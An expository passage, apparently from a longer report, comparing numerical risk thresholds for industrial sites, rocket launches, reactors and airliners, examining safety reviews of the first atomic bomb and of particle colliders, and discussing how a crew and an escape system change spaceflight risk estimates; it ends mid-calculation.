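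### The British three-band scheme

HSE combines these approaches by dividing risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless its operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
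| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually ask for more |

According to Risktec, a consultancy, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in dangerous trades such as mining, quarrying and deep-sea fishing. The limit for the public is ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. A risk at the lower boundary, 1 in a million, adds little to everyday risk, since HSE puts the overall chance of dying at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

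In the middle band, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test of gross disproportion comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a case about whether a mine's operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE explains, the Court of Appeal held that the greater the risk, the less weight should be given to the cost of removing it.

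Suppose a safety system at a chemical plant would halve the yearly risk of death for 200 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and would last 20 years:

Deaths prevented = 200 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.2

If each death prevented is valued at £1 million, the benefit is £200,000. A system costing £400,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British test would probably require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the system cost £10 million, or 50 times the benefit, the company could refuse. The courts have given little guidance on which costs between those two figures are grossly disproportionate.

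Most activities fall in the middle band, so the numerical limits decide fewer cases than they seem to. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers and 1 in 15,000 workers in mining and quarrying died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. What a company must do depends mainly on good practice in its industry. A system that has never been used may have no good practice to follow. In that case, HSE looks to comparable activities and asks for stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, much like the reasoning behind a skeptical prior.

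HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. British industry uses them widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often misapply them.

### Accident frequency and number of deaths

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish a plant that might kill one neighbour from one that might kill a thousand, if each neighbour's chance of dying is the same. To tell the two apart, analysts draw an FN-curve, which plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step is a tenfold increase, and the limit on the curve is a straight line that slopes downwards.

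HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It is based on the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk they posed to people nearby, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, an analyst has to choose how steeply the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

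| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope of −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000,000 |

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. F × N is then constant along the line, so accidents that kill 10 to 100 people can contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. General Atomic, a reactor company, used this slope in an early proposal for a nuclear safety goal and called it "equi-risk". With a slope of −2, an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare. Anyone who chooses this slope considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

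The NRC's advisers proposed a milder form of this aversion in 1980. They would have raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 100 people would have counted as about 250 deaths, while 100 accidents that killed one person each would have counted as 100.

There are good reasons to treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that together kill the same number of people. A large accident can destroy a whole community, overwhelm its hospitals and make people lose trust in an industry they depend on. But each victim loses just as much in a small accident, and a regulator that spends heavily to prevent one disaster may let more people die in ordinary accidents.

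An FN limit can also reject the safer of two plants. Suppose a regulator uses the line with a slope of −1. One plant has only one possible accident, which would kill 60 people and has a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year. The plant fails the limit, although its expected deaths are only 0.015 a year. Another plant's FN curve is 1% below the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000, and no possible accident there would kill more. This plant passes, although its expected deaths are 0.074 a year, about five times as many.

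The result also depends on what counts as one site. A company could pass more easily by assessing two halves of a chemical works separately, so HSE treats all the units a company controls in one place as one site. Even then, 100 sites at the limit would together have an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every 50 years. HSE also warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

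### Thresholds in force in 2026

The table gives the main public-risk thresholds for American launches and reactors and for airliners, with the British limit for comparison.

| What the threshold covers | Level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US launches, public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | Binding |
| US launches, any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty, per launch | Binding |
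| US reactors, people living nearby | 0.1% of their other risk of accidental death, and 0.1% of their other risk of cancer death | Policy goal |
| US reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark for judging regulations |
| US reactors, large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Guideline |
| Airliners, each type of catastrophic failure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
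| British industrial sites, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | Guideline |

The launch limits are the strictest in law. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the federal regulation in force in August 2026, allows a company to launch only if the flight meets all of these limits. The regulation counts a death or a serious injury as a casualty. A return from orbit has a separate limit. Since 2016, the FAA has required companies to add the risks from three hazards and compare the total with the limit.

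Expected casualties are the probability of failure multiplied by the average casualties per failure, so a less reliable rocket has to do less harm when it fails to meet the same limit on expected casualties. A first-time developer's rocket, which has an initial failure probability of 86% under the FAA's 2005 method, can cause no more than about 0.00012 casualties per failure on average. A rocket that fails 4% of the time can cause 0.0025, over 20 times as many, so it could be allowed to fly over more densely populated land.

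The nuclear figures are less binding. In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing standards, and its policy later repeated that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The figures are also not fully consistent. To meet the guideline for large releases, a plant that only just met the core-damage benchmark would need a containment building that failed in no more than 1 in 100 core-damage accidents, but the NRC accepted a target of 1 in 10 for the next generation of designs.

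Some of these numbers may soon gain legal force. In 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would use them to judge changes to existing plants. A change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million per reactor-year to the core-damage frequency (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026), and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

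For new types of reactor, the NRC has moved away from a fixed number. Core damage is a poor measure of risk for some of them, such as designs whose fuel is already molten. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) suggested that a broader measure could support rules for every technology. The rule now in force, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires such a measure and requires plants to meet risk objectives "acceptable" to the NRC, but it gives no figure. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that applicants cannot tell from the rule what is safe enough. In August 2026 the commission published draft guidance, NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and invited comments until 21 September.

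American and European aviation regulations require every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means no more than about one per billion flight hours.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Aviation's 1 in 1 billion looks 100,000 times stricter than the core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but the first figure is per hour and the second is per year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, aviation's limit becomes:

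3,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 3 in 1 million a year

The airliner limit of 3 in a million a year for each type of catastrophic failure is only about 33 times stricter than the reactor figure of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the airliner has 100 such types of failure, each exactly at its limit, the total is 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the reactor figure. The consequences also differ. A catastrophic failure in flight will usually kill most of the people aboard, whereas the core damage at Three Mile Island killed nobody, though a worse reactor accident can force whole towns to evacuate.

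Limits per launch need care when compared with yearly limits, because the total risk they allow in a year grows with the number of launches. The FAA's individual limit is 1 in a million per launch, while the upper boundary of HSE's broadly acceptable band is 1 in a million a year. Florida's Space Coast now has about 100 launches a year. Someone who faced the full FAA limit at every one would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, the highest that HSE considers tolerable for the public. The actual risk of death is much lower, because the FAA's figure covers serious injuries as well as deaths and nobody is likely to be in the most dangerous permitted place for every launch.

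### Objections to thresholds

A single limit can hide who bears the risk. An expected casualty count of 0.0001 could mean a tiny risk to each of ten million people, or a 1 in 100,000 risk to each of ten people living beside the launch site. The FAA's individual limit rules out the second case. Averages can also hide differences in risk. In the late 1990s, the risk of dying from a gas accident in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but it was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks. The NRC's objective for accidental deaths also uses an average person near the plant, although its advisers had proposed limits for the most exposed people. British guidance is better on this point, because HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* considers hypothetical people at greatest risk and counts any danger that a safety measure shifts onto somebody else.

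No limit on individual risk can make it fair for one group to take the benefits while another takes the risk. *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* raises this problem and leaves it to Parliament to settle after consulting both groups. That seems right, since the people at risk can then at least influence the decision.

A published limit also gives builders a reason to adjust their estimates until they pass. The choice of reference class can move the starting failure probability of an experienced developer's new rocket from 0.40 to 0.13, which would let the rocket meet the same limit with three times as many casualties per failure. Under the NRC's 2026 proposal, operators would generally not have to analyse accidents whose initial cause is estimated to occur less than once in a million reactor-years, so a small change to an estimate near that figure could remove an accident from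 the analysis.

Regulators can make it harder for an analyst to get around a numerical limit. The NRC proposal applies its cut-off to the upper 95% confidence limit instead of the best estimate, and the FAA requires results that agree with past accidents and tests or are more cautious. In 1985 the NRC's staff and advisers also supported limiting any single issue to about 10% of a safety objective, which leaves room for mistakes elsewhere. A determined analyst could still get around these measures, but without a number, the same analyst could argue about what "acceptable" means, which outsiders would find even harder to check.

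The last objection is that fixed limits ignore benefits. The FAA allows the same risk for a launch that carries a weather satellite as for one that carries tourists. In its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (March 2026), an FAA committee of industry and government members argued that the limits may be holding back useful launches. The FAA had suggested to the committee that the whole industry have a yearly risk allowance based on its value to the country, with each mission's limit depending on how much the rocket could carry. The members could not agree on this proposal. Carrying capacity is a poor measure of value, because a light payload can be more useful than a heavy one.

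A fixed limit also protects bystanders from being put in serious danger for the sake of a large benefit to other people. Regulators can still consider benefits when they set the limit, as HSE does when it tolerates more risk from activities that supply jobs or electricity.

The committee made a better argument for reviewing old limits. The FAA's figures match those that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago, but companies now also have to count the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas. A launch that would once have met the limits can therefore exceed them today, even though it is no more dangerous. The committee added that strict limits on flying over land push launches over the same stretches of ocean, which increases the risk to ships there.

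## Catastrophes that could happen only once

Regulators can check their risk limits for rockets and chemical plants against past failures, because there have been enough of them to estimate a rate. For a few first uses, however, the worst outcome would kill everyone on Earth. Nobody could observe the rate of such an outcome, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than usual, because only survivors can look back on it. Whoever approves the first use has to rely on scientific arguments that the disaster will not happen, and judge how far to trust them.

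### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

By 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. If fusion heated the surrounding gas or water faster than the energy escaped, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled that several scientists did the calculations and ruled this out, in a 1991 interview described in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

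The best-known version is a 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at any temperature, so the fire would go out. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers their argument convincing but notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

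Their report gave no probability of disaster. The figure usually quoted comes from Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Later accounts misstated the number. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, one-ninth of the figure Buck reported.

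Bethe rejected the figure. After another physicist revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, according to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up. Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it, but thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck.

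If so, three in a million is more useful as evidence of what Compton would accept than as an estimate of the risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, which may have seemed tolerable in a war that was killing millions every year. But Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with any limit above zero.

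### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but added that the collider might produce strangelets, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Some also feared that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

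Wilczek and three other physicists reviewed these dangers in a report for Brookhaven. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory, which made every step towards a dangerous strangelet look unlikely. They also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and none had made empty space collapse. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years, so the chance that it would cause a collapse was at most roughly:

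2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

To assess the risk from strangelets, they considered the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays and has clearly not turned into strange matter. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might move so fast that it would break up before it could do any harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on could produce a strangelet that is almost at rest.

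They looked instead at collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision could end up in a newly forming star and eventually make it explode like a supernova. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay long before a star could form around it.

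The table gives the bounds from both groups for ten years of RHIC. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive, a calculation Kent did for some of the bounds.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
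| Moon, heavy nuclei at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | No useful bound |

Choosing which natural collisions to count is much like choosing a reference class for a new rocket. The more closely the collisions have to resemble RHIC's, the fewer there are to count and the weaker the bound becomes. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest bound because they thought iron collisions at lower energies were, if anything, more likely to produce strangelets.

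### How small a risk is small enough?

Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent showed that this did not follow from their own bound on the chance of catastrophe, which was 1 in 50 million over ten years. That is 1 in 500 million a year, so the bound would allow one expected catastrophe over 500 million years.

He mainly criticized physicists for judging the bounds by the standards of ordinary risks. Most people ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of their own death, but the same chance of killing everyone comes to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's review called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But regulators do the same multiplication for rocket debris, and it is hard to see why it would become invalid when more people are at risk.

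The first version of the Brookhaven review said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed that phrase, declined to say what bound would be acceptable, and stressed that their case rested on theory.

To see what existing policy would require, Kent took a British guideline for radioactive waste. It called for a risk below one in a million a year for events that might kill about five people. If the allowed probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the equivalent for six billion people is:

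1/1,000,000 × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^15 a year

Counting the people who would never be born makes the limit even stricter. If humanity could otherwise maintain a population of ten billion for another billion years, Kent's limit falls to 1 in 10^22 a year.

Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN considered an "asteroid test" instead, which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 bystanders a year by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. This is a strong objection, though Kent left the benefits of research out of his own limits. He accepted that physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 1 in 10^15.

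These figures are all upper bounds, and Kent emphasised that the evidence is consistent with no risk at all. But the Moon bounds are weaker than they look, because each is the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires a bound three times as high, or 1 in 33,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

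The argument about empty space has a further problem, because nobody would be alive to notice if space had collapsed here. Every observer therefore finds that no collapse has happened, however dangerous the collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the Earth's age. If collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. Because the relevant collisions happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as they do in accelerators, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

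Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the Earth's age is no evidence about dangers that can only strike planets that already exist. This objection matters less for a collapse of empty space, which would also prevent later planets from forming. But he added that on cautious assumptions nature's lead over accelerators might be only tenfold, which would make the bound 100 times weaker.

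### CERN's changing argument

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the main fear was black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams found that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. A leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004, and CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on the theory.

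Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one made at the LHC might stay. They therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Black holes that could consume the Earth within billions of years would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers still observe such stars.

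This is a much better argument than those it replaced. But four of its five authors worked at CERN, and Johnson quotes Ellis as later calling such reviews a "foregone conclusion". More powerful colliders also need new calculations. The method that Dar and colleagues used for RHIC would show only that the risk from ten years of heavy-nucleus collisions at the LHC is below about 1 in 1,000, and they recommended looking for a better bound. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) redid the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

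### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, added the possibility that it is not:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000:

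0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The chance of disaster is now about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the original calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. The same possibility of error would hardly change a reported risk of 10%.

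A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

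A mistake may lie in the theory, the model built from it, or the calculation. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet's interior. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

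The best reply is that a flawed argument for safety does not make an experiment dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make strangelets any more likely. Kent had similarly conceded in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that the flaws he had found did not affect the theoretical arguments. The chance of disaster if the argument is unsound therefore needs its own estimate, which may be tiny. The table changes only this number from the example.

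| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if a safety argument is unsound is very hard to estimate. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. The chance of disaster if the argument was unsound would then have to be below 0.15%, and they did not think anyone had justified such a low figure. It is probably far lower, since a disaster would require physics that no experiment has shown and that has had no visible effect on stars, but this argument could also be wrong.

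Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related objection that anyone could block a project by claiming that it might cause a large enough catastrophe, but considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of catastrophe are far from tiny.

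Adding a separate argument can reduce the risk more than further work on the original one. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are unsound is 1 in a million. But the arguments that the LHC is safe rely on much of the same physics, so they could fail together, just as separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs.

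### Extending the British limit to everyone

Kent's limits start from radiation policy, but HSE's FN limit for industrial sites, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths, offers another starting point. With a slope of −1, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is always:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

Dividing 0.01 by any number of deaths gives the highest allowed frequency. A slope of −2 gives far stricter limits.

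| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope of −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | About 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 10^20 |

These figures are only an illustrative extrapolation of the British limit, and no regulator has adopted them. The limit comes from the Canvey Island decision alone, and HSE doubts that it suits even a burst dam. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 deaths it covers. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* did assume a slope of −1, but only for judging accidents at chemical sites.

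A slope of −1 also treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths and gives no weight to future generations. The limit applies to each site separately, which makes less sense when every site threatens the same eight billion people. A thousand projects that each just met the limit would together have a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 million, slightly more than the asteroid test would allow for a single project.

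It would also be very hard to show that a project met a limit of one in a trillion. If the safety argument had a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below about one in a billion. A limit this strict therefore mostly tests how much confidence the argument deserves.

Kent wanted the limit on acceptable risk settled well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Such experts may be hard to find. Johnson notes that, by CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to prove that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

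## How crew, consequences and other constraints change the numbers

The more harm a failure could do, the lower the probability of failure that regulators will accept. The chance that an engine fails does not depend on who would die if it did, so the potential harm is not a reason to raise the estimated probability, even if optimism seems reckless when lives are at stake.

### Keeping the estimate apart from the stakes

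Suppose a space agency accepts a 1 in 50 chance of losing an uncrewed probe but only a 1 in 500 chance of losing a crew. Its rocket has no escape system and fails once in 100 flights, so it may carry the probe but not the crew. The agency has already allowed for the value of human life by setting a stricter limit for crew. If its analysts also triple the estimated failure probability whenever people are aboard, they effectively tighten the crew limit to 1 in 1,500, which the agency did not choose. Their estimate will also no longer match the flight record, because the rocket will still fail about once in 100 flights.

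In 1985, NASA argued that the shuttle's chance of success had to be close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. This was a mistake, because carrying people makes a rocket safer only if engineers do something differently as a result. If they replace a weak valve before the first crewed flight, the estimated probability of failure should fall, but a promise to be careful should not change it.

The best argument for deliberately using a high figure is that some errors cost more than others. Suppose each percentage point by which an estimate is too low does four times as much harm as each point by which it is too high. An analyst should then raise the figure until there is only a 20% chance that the true value is higher, because the two risks balance there:

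0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1

The upper end of the FAA's 60% interval is at roughly this level, so the FAA's method suits a regulator that considers an underestimate four times as bad as an overestimate. A 95% upper limit would suit one that considers it 19 times as bad. The analyst's belief about the rocket is the same in both cases and only the planning figure differs, so a safety analysis should also state the best estimate.

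In an FAA example, a rocket's failures divide about evenly between two stages. To be cautious, the analyst assigns 60% of them to whichever stage endangers the public more, which is the first at Vandenberg and the second at Cape Canaveral. Both splits cannot be true of the same rocket, but each is within the statistical range that the data support. The FAA lets operators vary a probability only within that range.

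Figures chosen this way work for checking one launch against a limit, but they can mislead anyone comparing two launches. Suppose the rocket fails on 4% of flights. At one site, a first-stage failure would cause an average of 0.003 casualties and a second-stage failure 0.001. At another site, a failure of either stage would cause an average of 0.0021.

| Site | Expected casualties, even split | Expected casualties, cautious split |
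|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.000080 | 0.000088 |
| Second site | 0.000084 | 0.000084 |

Both sites meet the FAA's limit of 0.0001 on either calculation. The best estimate of risk is lower at the first site, but the cautious estimate is lower at the second. A company that used the cautious figures to choose between them would pick the second, where it expects to harm slightly more people.

### Counting the same caution twice

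The FAA suggests that an operator could also use different splits for different hazards at the same site, such as debris and toxic gas. Adding the hazards together can then give the wrong total. Suppose a first-stage failure would release gas that causes an average of 0.002 casualties, and a second-stage failure would drop debris that also causes an average of 0.002. The average is then 0.002 casualties per failure, however the failures divide between the stages. An analyst who assigns 60% of failures to the first stage for the gas and 60% to the second stage for the debris gets 0.0024, which is 20% too high because the two assignments add up to 120% of the failures.

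The error grows when an analyst makes several cautious choices. Suppose the risk to a town is the product of four quantities: the chance of a failure, the chance that debris reaches the town, the number of people in its path, and the chance that it hits each of them. For each quantity, the analyst has a middle estimate and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true value is more than twice as high. If the analyst doubles all four to be cautious, the calculated risk is 16 times what the middle estimates give.

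If the four errors are unrelated, they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. If each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 10% chance that the true risk is more than four times the middle estimate, and only about a 1 in 200 chance that it is more than 16 times. The stacked figure of 16 times would be right only if the errors always occurred together. The analyst meant to allow for a 10% chance of error but, by using that figure, set a far stricter standard.

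Adding a margin for unknown risks can also count some failures twice. Benjamin and colleagues proposed their ratios to correct engineering analyses, which leave out failures that nobody foresaw. A failure rate from the flight record already includes those failures. An analyst who applied a margin ratio of 2 to Cross and Vesely's 10% for new rockets would add 20 percentage points for failures already counted and get 30%.

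It is safer to carry the best estimate and its range through the whole calculation, and then choose a cautious point in the final range. The decision-maker can then see how much caution the result contains before comparing it with a limit that may also be cautious.

### What a crew changes

A crewed vehicle has to meet stricter engineering requirements. NASA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, according to Spaceflight Now, and that astronauts can take manual control in every phase of flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) describes a dispute over whether SpaceX's Moon lander meets the manual control requirement. NASA waived that requirement for the company's Crew Dragon capsule, but SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years before any astronaut boarded, and the lander will not have a similar flight record.

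Carrying people also adds equipment that can fail. Suppose a capsule has a 1 in 200 chance of being lost on an uncrewed flight, and its life support would have a 1 in 400 chance of failing fatally on the same flight with a crew. The crew's risk is about 1 in 133 unless other changes reduce it. Bill Gerstenmaier, then head of NASA's human spaceflight programmes, warned that a backup system can have a similar effect. He said, as quoted by The Space Review, that a backup gives the official estimate "a nice bump" but also makes the vehicle more complex. An analysis that counts the backup's benefit but overlooks the new ways to fail will show an improvement even if the vehicle has become more dangerous.

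The estimate also depends on the stage of the vehicle's life it describes. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, a set of NASA slides (Groen, 2011), reports that past programmes had generally estimated the risk of a mature design. A crewed vehicle's estimated risk can therefore meet a NASA limit while its first crew faces a much higher risk.

### The escape system

An escape system pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket. The crew dies during ascent only if the rocket fails and the escape fails too:

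P(loss of crew on ascent) = P(launch failure) × (1 − P(escape succeeds))

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied this formula when the Falcon 9 had flown 19 times, with 18 successes followed by a failure. They put the chance that the next flight would fail at 6.2%, and took 80% to 90% as a reasonable range for the success of an escape:

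0.062 × 0.20 = 0.0124, or 1 in 81

0.062 × 0.10 = 0.0062, or about 1 in 160

NASA then required the chance of losing the crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. To meet that requirement with that rocket, the escape system would have had to work more than 98% of the time. If the escape system worked 85% of the time, the rocket would have had to succeed on 99.3% of flights. Everett and Dezfuli gave the rocket a 3% chance of being that reliable on its next flight and a 6% chance by its 40th. Even if the rocket never failed again, their average estimate of its reliability would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

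The Falcon 9 first carried astronauts in May 2020, after more than 80 flights. It had not failed in flight since 2015, although one had exploded on the pad in 2016 before an engine test. NASA did not have to wait for flight 129, because it judges compliance by a probabilistic risk assessment. Everett and Dezfuli considered such an assessment "scant evidence" of the actual risk. Their forecast was probably too pessimistic, since they began by treating every initial reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, even though SpaceX had already flown a smaller rocket.

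A single figure for escape success can also mislead, because some failures are much easier to survive than others. Suppose half of a rocket's failures are gentle engine shutdowns, from which the crew escapes 98% of the time, and the other half are explosions, from which it escapes 72% of the time. The average is 85%. With a 6.2% chance of launch failure, the crew's risk is:

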